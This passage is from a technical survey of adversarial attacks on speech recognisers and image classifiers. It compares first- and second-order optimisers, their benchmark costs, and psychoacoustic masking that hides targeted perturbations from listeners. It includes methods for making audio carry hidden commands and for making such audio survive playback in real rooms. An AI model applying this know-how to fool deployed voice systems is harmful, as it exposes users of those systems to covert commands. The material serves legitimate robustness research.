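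They also bound the difference in loss between the best possible attack and the best quadratic one by

2ε‖g‖ + 2ε²‖H‖ + ε³M/3

where M limits the third derivatives. The first two terms are unnecessary. The quadratic attack maximises the quadratic by definition, so no other attack can score higher on it, and only the approximation error, ε³M/3, remains. The proof assumes three continuous derivatives, which ReLU networks don't have.

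Tsiligkaridis and Roberts mainly used the quadratic to train models. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to a Euclidean norm of 0.5, their model kept 66.9% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Training against PGD gave 68.8%, but used ten gradients per attack, compared with four for their method.

### The Hessian-free attack

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning*, use a Krylov method to approximate H⁻¹g. The journal version is *Developing Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Training* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Each iteration has four parts:

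1. Compute the gradient g and use it as the first guess for H⁻¹g.
2. Build Krylov directions from Hessian-vector products, each estimated from two gradients.
3. Use the generalised minimum residual method (GMRES) to find the combination d that makes Hd as close as possible to g. Stop adding directions once the relative error falls below a tolerance τ.
4. Move the image by a fraction of d, and clip the result to the permitted range.

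Qian and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, a set of 100,000 larger pictures in 100 classes. They let each pixel change by at most 8/255 of the brightness range. The table shows the accuracy of the ResNet18 network after different kinds of training. AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks, and *SOAR* (2020) is a defence based on a quadratic approximation of the loss.

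| Images and training | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack | Hessian-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.54% | 0.14% | 0.05% | 0.08% |
| CIFAR-10, against PGD | 80.64% | 42.86% | 40.59% | 38.19% |
| CIFAR-10, SOAR | 87.95% | 56.06% | 19.66% | 35.45% |
| CIFAR-10, against Hessian-free | 85.47% | 54.72% | 45.98% | 49.27% |
| ImageNet-100, against PGD | 78.26% | 55.37% | 48.66% | 40.31% |
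| ImageNet-100, against Hessian-free | 84.50% | 62.84% | 52.99% | 47.90% |

The Hessian-free attack beat AutoAttack by 8 percentage points on the PGD-trained ImageNet-100 model and by 2 points on the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model. AutoAttack was stronger on the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, the SOAR model and the model trained against the Hessian-free attack.

The MNIST results are harder to trust because the networks in the Hessian-free tests seem unusually fragile. The PGD-trained ResNet18 kept only 55.89% accuracy under PGD and 30.85% under the Hessian-free attack. Pintor and colleagues list a well-known PGD-trained MNIST model that keeps 88% accuracy at a limit of 0.3, nearly ten times the limit used in those tests.

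The attack took fewer than four iterations, compared with 7 or 20 for PGD, but each of its iterations takes much more computation. Qian and colleagues recommend a τ between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. In that range, GMRES used 43 to 71 directions for MNIST, 65 to 117 for CIFAR-10 and 746 to 1,324 for ImageNet, and each direction required about one gradient. On an RTX 3090 graphics card, the attack took an hour longer than AutoAttack to process all of CIFAR-10.

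Qian and colleagues write that the method needs no extra storage, but GMRES has to store its directions. For one 224×224 image, 746 directions take about 450 MB. If ten seconds of speech needed 746 to 1,324 directions, they would take about 0.5 to 0.8 GB, far less than 102 GB but much more than L-BFGS needs. Qian and colleagues chose GMRES because they took the Hessian to be non-symmetric. The Hessian of a function with continuous second derivatives is symmetric, so a method such as Lanczos could solve the same equations while keeping only a few directions in memory.

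The attack also uses surprisingly many Krylov directions. If ResNet18 has its usual ReLU units, the loss for ten classes can curve in at most nine independent directions, so the Hessian has no inverse and exact arithmetic would need no more than nine Krylov directions. The extra ones may come from kinks in the loss and from errors in the estimated Hessian-vector products. These errors depend on h, the distance between the points where the two gradients are taken. The attack worked best with h below 10⁻⁵, and at 10⁻² most of its images no longer fooled the model. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts instead chose h near 1 to capture how the slope changes across a whole neighbourhood.

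The derivation also has a sign error. Qian and colleagues set the slope of the quadratic to zero and get H⁻¹g, but the correct result is −H⁻¹g. When all the curvatures are positive, −H⁻¹g leads to the lowest loss, so H⁻¹g points uphill, but it is not the best uphill direction. For example, if the slopes are (1, 1), the curvatures are 100 and 1, and the perturbation has a Euclidean norm of 1, moving along H⁻¹g raises the quadratic by about 1.5, moving along the plain gradient raises it by 26.7, and moving in the best direction raises it by about 51. The quadratic model therefore doesn't explain why the attack did well in the tests.

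The tests also used a fixed perturbation limit, so they don't show how small a perturbation the attack could find. Qian and colleagues do report that its perturbations were smaller than PGD's, by 3.3 dB on ImageNet-100 and 5.4 dB on CIFAR-10. But the absolute values can't be right, because they put FGSM's peak signal-to-noise ratio at 74 to 76 dB, and changing nearly every pixel by 8/255 gives about 30 dB.

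Qian and colleagues mention a newer method by Ge and colleagues (2023) that reduces computation by estimating curvature through interpolation between two tables of first derivatives.

### Using curvature to rule out smaller perturbations

A limit on curvature can also give a lower bound on the smallest perturbation. If the slope of the score gap G can grow by at most K per unit of distance, then moving a distance R closes the gap by at most ‖∇G‖R + ½KR². Mustafa and colleagues derive a bound of this kind. For the curved boundary G = 10 − 5u − 2v², the starting slope ‖∇G‖ is 5 and K is 4, so no perturbation shorter than 1.31 can succeed, and the true minimum is 1.85.

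Singla and Feizi get a tighter bound from the penalty form. If I + cH has no negative eigenvalues at any input, the penalty problem is convex and an optimiser can find its global minimum. In the same example, this condition holds for c up to 0.25, and solving the problem at c = 0.25 proves that no perturbation shorter than 1.85 succeeds. On MNIST, their method found provably closest adversarial examples in 44% of cases for a two-layer network, 23% for three layers and 20% for four.

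The method needs a proven upper bound on the curvature of the whole model, and this bound can become very large in deep networks unless training keeps it down. Speech adds another difficulty because the curvature of a logarithmic frequency feature, −2/a², grows in magnitude without limit as the amplitude a approaches zero, unless the model sets a floor.

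## First-order and second-order methods compared

A search of the literature found no study that runs first-order and second-order attacks on the same speech recogniser. The best-known speech attacks use only gradients. For example, *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* uses Adam to optimise all its adversarial examples, and the least audible ones take 1,000 iterations in a first stage and 4,000 in a second. Simple arithmetic still shows when a second-order method would need less computation, and experiments on images and other audio models show what else affects the result.

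### Counting the cost

A comparison of two optimisers has to use the same recogniser, recordings, target phrases, loss, measure of perturbation size and test for success for both. Both should also start from the same point and run in the same number format.

The tester should compare methods by gradient evaluations rather than iterations, because the number of evaluations per iteration varies. A PGD iteration takes one, and an L-BFGS iteration takes one plus any that the line search needs. A Newton iteration with 20 Hessian-vector products takes 21 if the attacker estimates each product from the difference between two gradients, as *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) does for image classifiers. The attack by Qian and colleagues finishes in fewer than four iterations, but each iteration takes hundreds of gradient evaluations on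 large images. If the attacker computes Hessian-vector products exactly, the tester has to time them and convert the time into an equivalent number of gradient evaluations.

Failed attempts also add to the total computation, because PGD needs a new run for every limit on perturbation size tested, and the L-BFGS attack by Rauber and colleagues needs one for every penalty weight.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) applies such rules to attacks on image classifiers. It counts every forward pass (running the model) and backward pass (computing a gradient), stops the attack after 2,000 passes, and keeps the smallest successful perturbation found by then. Most attacks use one pass of each kind per step, so they get about 1,000 steps. Attacks with a fixed limit on perturbation size must split the 2,000 passes among ten limits. They double or halve the limit until they have one success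 and one failure, then repeatedly try a limit in between.

On a speech recogniser, the compute needed for 1,000 gradients would be enough for 1,000 Adam steps, ten PGD runs of 100 steps each, or 47 Newton steps with 20 Hessian-vector products each.

### A quadratic with condition number 100

The condition number of a quadratic is its largest curvature divided by its smallest. The two-sample loss from earlier, ½(100a² + b²), has a condition number of 100. Gradient descent with a fixed step size does best at 2/(100 + 1), or about 0.0198. Each step then shrinks the error along both axes by a factor of 99/101. Cutting the error a thousandfold takes

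ln 1,000 / ln(101/99) ≈ 346 steps,

and each step takes one gradient.

Newton's method reaches the minimum in one step if the attacker can solve Hs = −g. Suppose a long recording has curvatures between 1 and 100, and 20 Hessian-vector products give a good enough solution. Counting each product as one gradient, the whole attack then takes 21 gradients, about a sixteenth as many as gradient descent.

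Twenty products are enough only if the curvatures fall into a few clusters. For curvatures spread over the whole range, the usual guarantee comes from the conjugate gradient method, a Krylov method for symmetric Hessians with positive curvature. After k products, the remaining error is at most

2 × [(√100 − 1)/(√100 + 1)]ᵏ = 2 × (9/11)ᵏ

times the original, with the error in each direction weighted by its curvature. Twenty products guarantee only a 28-fold reduction. A thousandfold reduction takes 38 products, or 39 gradients in total.

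A real loss isn't quadratic, so the attacker has to recompute the curvature after each step. At 21 gradients per Newton step, 16 steps take 336 gradients, and the seventeenth brings the total past 346. At 39 gradients per step, Newton's method loses its advantage after eight steps. These break-even points are only a rough guide, because gradient descent would also need a different number of steps on a real loss.

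These figures also favor Newton's method because they assume plain gradient descent, which few attackers use. With ideal momentum settings, a first-order method solves the same quadratic in fewer than 60 gradients, which is enough for only two Newton steps at 21 gradients each. Adam and A-PGD both use momentum, although not with settings chosen for this problem.

An attacker may not need a thousandfold reduction either. If the attack starts from no perturbation, a hundredfold reduction brings the perturbation's Euclidean norm to within 1% of its final value, a difference of less than 0.1 dB. Plain gradient descent achieves a hundredfold reduction in 231 steps.

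### What speech does to the balance

Nobody seems to have measured the condition number of a speech recogniser's loss with respect to the audio, but it could be far above 100. In the earlier example, the second derivative of the logarithmic energy was 10,000 times as large in a quiet pause as in loud speech. Second-order methods can save more as the condition number grows. At 10,000, gradient descent would need about 34,500 steps for a thousandfold reduction, while conjugate gradient would need at most about 380 products.

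Adam can recover part of this saving because it uses a separate step size for each sample, so it can treat a pause differently from the loud speech next to it. It can't treat low and high frequencies differently in this way, because every sample in a frame contributes to all of them.

Another feature of speech that favours first-order methods is the number of independent directions in which the loss can curve. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) puts this number, the rank of the input Hessian, at no more than ten for a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has only ten output scores. A CTC recogniser with 150 frames and 29 symbols has 4,350 output scores, and the logarithm in the features adds more curvature. A Newton step on speech may therefore need many more Hessian-vector products than one on a small image.

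A targeted attack that starts from the original recording must change the audio enough to replace the whole transcript. In pauses, the quadratic approximation holds only for small changes, so the attack would probably need many short Newton steps. Curvature should be more useful for shrinking a perturbation that already works, since the remaining change is smaller.

Finally, estimated Hessian-vector products are sensitive to noise. The attacker subtracts two nearly equal gradients and divides by a small number, which magnifies rounding errors. Attacks that have to work in different rooms or with different background noises average the loss over random conditions, so unless the attacker uses the same random conditions for both gradients, their difference will partly reflect the change in conditions.

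### Evidence from image classifiers

*Hessian-based Analysis* tests both kinds of attack on images. Its second-order attacks did well on MNIST digits, but in most of the CIFAR-10 experiments they were weaker than variants of the gradient attacks. The paper suggests that this was because the low rank of the Hessian caused numerical problems for the conjugate gradient solver, and because the attacks maximised the loss when heading for the decision boundary would have been more effective. The low-rank problem might be less severe in a minimal-perturbation attack with an energy penalty, because the penalty adds curvature in every direction. The choice of objective would still be a problem, because optimising the wrong objective better doesn't help much.

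Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, took the losses from the L-BFGS attack and two first-order attacks, an iterated version of FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack, but ran all three with the same plain gradient update. Their results therefore concern losses and signed steps, and do not measure how L-BFGS performs as an optimiser.

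One study attacked a ResNet-50 classifier with 1,000 ImageNet pictures and counted the iterations until the classifier gave each picture the target label. One experiment multiplied every update by the same constant, and the other scaled the updates so that the absolute changes to all pixels added up to the same total.

| What the attack follows | Mean iterations, same multiplier | Mean iterations, same total change |
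|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the cross-entropy loss (L-BFGS attack) | 114 | 55 |
| Signs of that gradient (iterated FGSM) | 80 | 116 |
| Gradient of the target's score | 134 | 80 |
| Gradient of the Carlini-Wagner loss | 126 | 95 |

The signed step was the fastest when the steps used the same multiplier, partly because it moved the picture much further each time. It was the slowest when the steps were scaled to the same total change, but that scaling favours the gradient step. For a given total change, a step along the gradient always changes the loss at least as much as a signed step, to a first approximation. If the tester limited the largest change to any pixel instead, the signed step would be the best one. Testers comparing speech attacks would face the same choice, and they should scale the steps by whatever measure of size the attack is meant to minimise.

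The Carlini-Wagner loss took only about 3% longer to compute than the fastest alternative. Ozbulak and colleagues attribute the Carlini-Wagner attack's reputation for slowness to its long search for the smallest perturbation.

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks. For each image, they recorded the smallest perturbation that any attack found, and they scored each attack by how close it came to these best results across the full range of perturbation sizes. An attack that matched the best result on every image would score 100%, although smaller perturbations might exist.

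On CIFAR-10, with perturbations measured by the largest change to any pixel, A-PGD scored 97.5% and FGSM scored 62.9%. With the Euclidean norm, A-PGD and DDN tied at 92.9%. Nearly all the best attacks rescale the gradient so that its length doesn't determine the step size, and many reduce the step size during the run. Only a few use Adam or momentum. The benchmark has no L-BFGS attack. It includes the trust-region attack by Yao and colleagues, which finished outside the top five, but that attack's published speed-up came from its first-order version.

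Some of the largest differences were between programs that were supposed to run the same attack. One implementation of A-PGD scored 26% for the sum of the changes, while the original code scored 90.9%. The weaker program started from five random points instead of one and used up its allowance before it could try smaller limits. On ImageNet, the original A-PGD code scored 36.2% for the Euclidean norm and 39.1% for the largest change, while a version in another library scored 95.9% and 97%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original used the cross-entropy loss and the other version used a loss based on differences between class scores. The loss may not explain the whole gap, since both programs were among the best on CIFAR-10.

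Floris, Mura and colleagues (2023) tested the loss more cleanly in *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization*, an earlier paper on the adjustable FMN attack. They combined two losses with two optimisers (Adam and gradient descent with momentum) and four step-size schedules, and tuned every combination on 100 CIFAR-10 images for each of nine robust classifiers. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the classifiers kept an average accuracy of 64% to 68% when the attack used the difference between class scores, and 83% to 96% when it used cross-entropy. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack, so every combination with score differences beat every combination with cross-entropy.

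The choice of optimiser also mattered more with cross-entropy, the worse loss, than with score differences. With the same schedule, switching between Adam and gradient descent changed the average by at most 6 percentage points with cross-entropy and at most 3 with score differences. Adam with a schedule that cuts the step size when progress stalls was the best combination with score differences, at 64%, but tied for worst with cross-entropy, at 96%.

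Cross-entropy can be the better choice. In the equal-change experiment by Ozbulak and colleagues, it needed the fewest iterations and the smallest Euclidean perturbation. They attacked an ordinary classifier and aimed for a particular label, whereas Floris and colleagues attacked robust classifiers and accepted any wrong label.

### Evidence from audio

*Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* compares five first-order optimisers for finding a single perturbation that fools an audio classifier on many clips. Its penalty attack minimises the perturbation's level in decibels plus a loss based on class scores. Adam needed fewer iterations than AdaGrad, RMSProp, plain gradient descent and gradient descent with Nesterov momentum, and all five reached relatively similar solutions. The paper gives no figures for this comparison.

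*Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (Jati, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger difference. Its model identifies which of 251 people is speaking, and the attacks try to make it name anyone else. The version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that minimises the perturbation's largest sample had an average SNR about 30 dB higher than FGSM and PGD, so its perturbations had roughly a thirtieth of the amplitude.

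This difference comes from the attacks' formulations. All three attacks are first-order, but the objectives of FGSM and PGD don't reward perturbations smaller than their limit. At a limit of 0.002, PGD had an SNR of about 30 dB and reduced the model's accuracy from 94% to zero. Jati and colleagues report that it still reduced accuracy to zero at 40 dB. At least 10 dB of the 30 dB gap therefore came from giving PGD a looser limit than it needed. A search over limits, like the one in *AttackBench*, would have removed that part of the gap and perhaps more.

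*TransferBreaker* compares several attacks on speech recognisers under the same limit on perturbation size, which guarantees an SNR of at least 27 dB. The attacker computes each perturbation on a public model and applies it to a private version that its owner has fine-tuned to resist such attacks. The paper's own attack, Advance-PGD, is a 50-step PGD with momentum that halves its step size after ten steps without progress. The paper abbreviates it to A-PGD, but it is not Croce and Hein's attack of that name. The table gives the word error rate of the defended models, so higher numbers mean stronger attacks.

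| Attack | Polish: Whisper / Wav2Vec2 / MMS | Portuguese: Whisper / Wav2Vec2 / MMS | Average of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance-PGD, 50 steps | 24.2 / 24.8 / 17.2 | 21.7 / 32.7 / 23.1 | 24.0 |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 22.5 / 23.8 / 17.0 | 25.3 / 32.6 / 23.5 | 24.1 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 23.5 / 23.2 / 16.5 | 23.7 / 29.4 / 22.9 | 23.2 |
| Adapted AutoAttack | 22.7 / 22.8 / 16.3 | 21.4 / 28.7 / 22.5 | 22.4 |
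| Advance-PGD with random changes to the audio | 26.0 / 26.3 / 18.6 | 24.9 / 34.3 / 25.7 | 26.0 |

Among the first four attacks, Advance-PGD did best on all three Polish models. On the Portuguese models, 1,000-step PGD did clearly better on Whisper and slightly better on MMS, but was 0.1 points behind on Wav2Vec2. On average the two attacks perform practically equally, although Advance-PGD computes a twentieth as many gradients.

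The Carlini-Wagner attack ran Adam for 1,000 steps, with five rounds of search over the penalty weight. Its penalty on perturbation energy put it at a disadvantage, because the comparison gave no credit for perturbations quieter than the limit. The adapted AutoAttack is a rare use of Croce and Hein's A-PGD on speech. It combines A-PGD with a gradient-free attack and leaves out AutoAttack's other two parts, because they need class scores or a kind of decision boundary that transcripts don't provide.

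The attack in the last row optimises a different objective. At each step, the attacker makes a small random change to the audio, such as shifting, stretching or filtering it, before computing the gradient. This favours perturbations that don't depend on the details of one model. It raised the error rate by 1.4 to 3.2 points in all six cases without adding any steps. The results measure how well attacks transfer to another model at a fixed perturbation size, so they can't be used to rank the attacks by the smallest perturbation each would find with white-box access.

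Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, argue that the space an attack searches matters more than the optimiser. Their tool, GATAS, creates speech with a text-to-speech model and adjusts one number for each speech sound, using a gradient-free evolutionary search. They compared it with PGD and with the same evolutionary search applied to the waveform, where it mixes the speech with random noise. They used 100 sentences and targeted Whisper tiny, the smallest Whisper model.

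| Attack | Transcripts changed | Estimated naturalness (1 to 5) | Spectrogram distance | Mean queries | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATAS | 98% | 4.47 | 0.017 | 5,067 | 222 s |
| Evolutionary search on the waveform | 99% | 2.11 | 0.106 | 7,039 | 362 s |
| PGD on the waveform | 100% | 4.44 | 0.045 | 200 | 16 s |

With the same evolutionary search, moving from the waveform to speech sounds more than doubled the naturalness score. But PGD got almost the same score on the waveform with far fewer queries, so the results support the claim only for searches without gradients. Even in those searches, the waveform version could only mix in noise, which gave it less freedom than PGD. PGD also changed about three times as much of the transcript as GATAS did, measured in characters. Listeners rated the sound quality of GATAS higher, at 4.81 out of 5 against 3.73 for PGD.

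### Does the loss matter more than the order?

On images, most evidence suggests that the choice of loss matters more than the use of second-order information. Floris and colleagues found that switching from cross-entropy to score differences changed average accuracy by 16 to 32 points, depending on the optimiser and schedule. When Yao and colleagues added the Hessian to their trust-region attack and kept everything else the same, accuracy changed by less than two points. The two papers used different attacks and classifiers, so these effects are only roughly comparable. The Hessian might also help more on a worse-conditioned loss.

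For speech recognisers, it is too early to say that the loss matters more than the order of the method, because there are figures for the effect of other changes but none for adding curvature. Carlini and Wagner's second loss made their perturbations 7 dB quieter, although their second stage also started from a better point and had an easier goal. The random changes in *TransferBreaker* made more difference than running PGD for 20 times as many steps.

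A tester could settle this for any one recogniser by running Adam and L-BFGS with both the CTC loss and the margin loss, starting all four attacks from the same successful perturbations and giving each the same number of gradient evaluations. The margin loss has kinks where a frame's target symbol becomes the highest-scoring one, and L-BFGS handles kinks badly, so the tester should also try a smoothed version before attributing poor results to the optimiser.

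## Why the smallest change is not always the least audible

The attacks described so far keep the peak or the energy of the perturbation small, but neither measure determines whether a person will hear it. A loud sound can hide a quieter one, an effect called masking. An attacker who puts the perturbation where the speech masks it can use much more energy than one who ignores masking, and listeners may still notice it less.

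### How masking works

Frequency masking hides sounds that are close in pitch to a louder sound playing at the same time. Temporal masking hides sounds that follow a louder one at the same pitch. According to *Dompteur* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021), the ear needs up to a few hundred milliseconds to recover from a loud sound. A weaker form of temporal masking hides sounds that come just before the loud one. MP3 files are small partly because the encoder discards sounds that the rest of the recording masks.

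*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, which Qin and colleagues published in 2019, gives formulas for a masking threshold, the level below which a listener should not hear an added sound. The method uses only frequency masking. It cuts the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples (128 milliseconds), each starting 512 samples after the last, and measures the level at 1,025 frequencies in each window. It then shifts the levels so that the loudest is 96 dB, and calculates the threshold in three steps:

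1. Find the maskers. A masker is a peak in the spectrum that a person could hear in silence and that is the loudest sound within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides the main range of hearing into 24 bands, each one Bark wide.
2. Calculate what each masker hides. For a masker with level P (above 40 dB) at position b on the Bark scale, the threshold d Bark away is P − 6.025 − 0.275b − 27d towards lower pitches, and P − 6.025 − 0.275b − [27 − 0.37(P − 40)]d towards higher ones.
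3. Add up the energies of these thresholds and of the threshold in quiet, which is the faintest level a person can hear in silence.

Suppose a window contains only a tone at 1,000 Hz, with a level of 96 dB. Its position is 8.5 Bark, and the formulas give these thresholds:

| Frequency | 500 Hz | 800 Hz | 1,000 Hz | 1,200 Hz | 2,000 Hz | 4,000 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 6 dB | 51 dB | 88 dB | 80 dB | 59 dB | 33 dB |

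The masking threshold falls by 27 dB per Bark towards lower pitches but only about 6 dB per Bark towards higher ones, so a loud sound mostly hides sounds higher in pitch. An added tone of 75 dB at 1,200 Hz is below the threshold and should be inaudible, while one of 20 dB at 500 Hz is 14 dB above it and should be heard. The 75 dB tone has about 300,000 times as much energy as the 20 dB tone, and its SNR is 21 dB rather than 76 dB. An attacker who minimised energy would therefore choose the 20 dB tone, which listeners should hear.

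During a pause, little or no other sound masks the perturbation, so the masking threshold drops towards the threshold in quiet. This is why the noise in pauses discussed earlier is so easy to notice.

The formulas treat every masker as a pure tone, but noise-like sounds mask more strongly, so the true threshold is often higher. The level of 96 dB also assumes a particular playback volume, so someone who turns up the volume may hear sounds that the formulas place below the threshold in quiet.

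### The 2018 attack on Kaldi

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues were the first to use masking in an attack on a speech recogniser (*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, 2018). They attacked Kaldi, an open toolkit with an older design than CTC or the encoder-decoder. Its neural network estimates which speech sound each frame contains, and a separate search finds the most likely words.

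The attack first uses forced alignment to find the timing at which the target phrase best fits the existing recording. It then follows the gradient, scaling it at each time and frequency by two factors between 0 and 1. One factor is larger where the perturbation is further below the hearing threshold, and the other is larger where the threshold is high. The parameter λ sets how many decibels the perturbation may rise above the threshold.

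With 500 iterations and no thresholds, the WER against the target was 1.43%, but the noise was clearly audible. Adding the thresholds with λ = 20 dB reduced the paper's index of audible noise from 11.6 to 7.0 dB but raised the WER to 64%. Forced alignment lowered these to 5.5 dB and 36%.

The paper's best-known results, a success rate of up to 98% and a computing time of under two minutes for a ten-second file, come from different tests. The attacks reached 98% on speech with up to 5,000 iterations and λ = 40 dB, which allows noise far above the threshold. The computing time is for 500 iterations on a six-core processor. With λ = 0, at least 91 of 100 attacks eventually succeeded, although they could need 500 to 1,000 iterations.

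Schönherr and colleagues played their adversarial examples to people wearing headphones in a soundproofed room. Twenty-two listeners transcribed the original recordings with a word error rate of 12.59% and the adversarial examples with a rate of 12.61%, and none of them understood the hidden phrases. In a second test, 27 listeners rated sound quality from 0 to 100 and scored the examples made with hearing thresholds significantly higher than those made without, but usually lower than the originals.

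The stricter setting, λ = 0, added more energy relative to the speech than λ = 20, with an average SNR of 19.4 dB against 21.8 dB. Yet its index of audible noise for speech was lower, at 3.1 dB against 5.5 dB, and listeners rated its examples slightly higher on average, though the difference in ratings was not significant. The SNR figures cover only successful attacks, so part of the SNR difference may come from which recordings were included.

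### The two-stage attack on Lingvo

Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, an encoder-decoder recogniser. They found it hard to push a large perturbation below the masking threshold while also producing the target phrase, so they split the task in two. The first stage looks for a perturbation with a small peak, much as Carlini and Wagner did. The second removes the limit on the peak and minimises

loss(x + δ, t) + α × average of max(level of δ − threshold, 0)

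where the average is over frequencies. If the perturbation is 5 dB above the threshold at one frequency and 20 dB below it at another, the two contribute 5 and 0. The attacker gains nothing by making the second one quieter still, so the perturbation can keep any energy that the speech already hides.

The weight α starts at 0.05. Every 20 iterations, the attack multiplies α by 1.2 if the current example works, and every 50 iterations it multiplies α by 0.8 if the example fails. Checking for failure less often gives the optimiser time to recover after each increase. In practice, the attack compares energies instead of decibels, because the logarithm can make the gradients unstable.

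The attack produced the exact target for all 1,000 recordings. Each target was about as long as the original transcript, because Qin and colleagues considered it unrealistic to fit a much longer sentence into a short clip.

### What listeners hear

In listening tests with 80 people recruited online, Qin and colleagues compared their examples with those made by Carlini and Wagner's method. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) ran a similar comparison with 25 colleagues and friends in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*. Their masked attack uses the masking threshold from the start instead of adding it in a second stage, and it distinguishes tonal maskers from noise-like ones.

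| Listeners' judgement | Original | Attack without masking | Masked attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains noise (Qin and colleagues) | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Identical to the original (Qin and colleagues) | 85% | 24% | 76% |
| Clean recording (Ettenhofer and colleagues) | 82% | 14% | 36% |
| Identical to the original (Ettenhofer and colleagues) | 90% | 0% | 44% |

Masking helped in both studies, but it did not make the perturbations inaudible. When people compared an original recording with one of Qin and colleagues' masked examples, they picked the original as more natural 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

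Ettenhofer and colleagues also measured an average SNR of 22.7 dB for the unmasked perturbations and 7.1 dB for the masked ones, so the masked ones had about 37 times as much energy. Yet when listeners ranked four kinds of attack from best to worst, the masked examples had an average rank of 1.18 and the unmasked ones 2.58. The paper's abstract calls the change in SNR an improvement, but the masked attack's SNR was much worse.

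*On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) argues that a claim of inaudibility must be tested in a soundproof room with controlled headphones, because researchers can't control the equipment or hearing of people they recruit online. If those people hear no difference on cheap loudspeakers, that is only weak evidence that nobody can hear one.

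Measured audibility also depends on what listeners are asked. *KenKu* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reports that nearly half or more of the examples made by earlier methods were perceptible. This finding concerns two methods that turn a spoken command into something like noise, and "perceptible" means that listeners understood the command. After one hearing, 60% of listeners understood the commands made by one method and 46% understood those made by the other. After two hearings, the figures were 80% and 71%. The paper's own method had nearly the same result as the better of the two, at 46% and 70%.

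They ran a separate test on commands hidden in songs. Only 14% to 19% of answers described songs altered by two earlier methods as normal, compared with 44% for their own method and 83% for unaltered songs. Although listeners often thought the altered songs sounded abnormal, no more than about 3% recognised the command in any of them, even after two hearings.

Standard measures of a perturbation's size are poor predictors of how audible listeners judge it to be. Vadillo and Santana describe the perturbations on their demonstration page as easily detectable, including one with a relative peak level of only −35 dB. They later had 36 people evaluate adversarial audio. In the University of the Basque Country's *how to fool audio models for ai*, Vadillo calls the search for a better measure an open problem and expects different kinds of audio to need different measures.

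Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, asked 200 volunteers how similar altered music clips sounded to the originals. They compared the listeners' ranking of the clips with the rankings given by several measures, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) scored 0.18 against direct ratings and 0.26 against choices between two clips. An established model of hearing did only slightly better on the choices, at 0.31, while a network trained on the task reached 0.65. The clips had generic distortions instead of optimised perturbations, and some had a different pitch or speed. SNR is a particularly bad measure of changes in pitch or speed because the altered waveform no longer lines up with the original.

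### Loudspeakers and rooms

An attack played aloud has to survive the loudspeaker, room echoes and the microphone. Qin and colleagues simulated 100 rooms and found that neither Carlini and Wagner's examples nor their own masked ones produced the target transcription in any of them. They then optimised the perturbation over many random rooms and allowed its peak to rise 300 units above the level that had worked in a single room. This produced the target 63% of the time, and allowing 400 units raised the rate to 65%.

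Listeners heard noise in 6% of the original recordings and in all of these adversarial examples. Adding the masking threshold reduced the share of adversarial examples with audible noise to 83%, but it also reduced the attack's success rate to 50%. Qin and colleagues did not get the attack to work fully through a real loudspeaker.

Ettenhofer and colleagues tested their attack in a real office. Optimising for simulated rooms lowered the SNR of their unmasked attack from 22.7 to 15.6 dB. The WER against the target phrase was 37% in simulated rooms but 95% in the office, even with the microphone 50 centimetres from the loudspeaker, and the system transcribed none of the office recordings as the exact phrase. After they matched the simulated echo times more closely to the office, it transcribed 8.4% of recordings exactly as the target.

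These results suggest that perturbations have to be larger to survive playback. Adding a masking penalty made Protopopov's playback attack on wav2vec 2.0, a CTC recogniser, more successful, although Protopopov had expected it to weaken the attack. With a penalty weight of 0.15, the attack produced the exact phrase in four of ten playbacks, compared with none of ten without the penalty. The computing time rose from 1 to 11.5 hours, and the perturbation still sounded like noise.

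Protopopov assumed that masking makes the perturbation smaller but did not report measurements of its size, which may have increased. When Ettenhofer and colleagues added masking to their room-tested attack, the SNR fell from 15.6 to 3.6 dB and the WER against the target in simulated rooms fell from 37% to 26%. Masking can therefore help an attack survive by letting it use more energy. In the wav2vec test, the longer optimisation may also have helped by giving the attack more time to adapt to more than 700 simulated rooms. Each result in that test comes from ten playbacks of one file, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

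### Attacks that rebuild the speech

A norm is even less useful if the attacker regenerates the whole waveform. Flipping the sign of every sample in a recording x makes practically no difference to how it sounds, but the perturbation is −2x, which has four times the energy of the speech, so the SNR is −6 dB.

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, don't add a signal to the waveform. They use WavLM, a network that has learned to describe speech from unlabelled recordings, to turn the recording into a sequence of features. They change the features slightly, and a vocoder, a network that produces a waveform from features, turns them back into sound:

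x′ = V(E(x) + d), where ‖d‖ is at most about 10% of ‖E(x)‖

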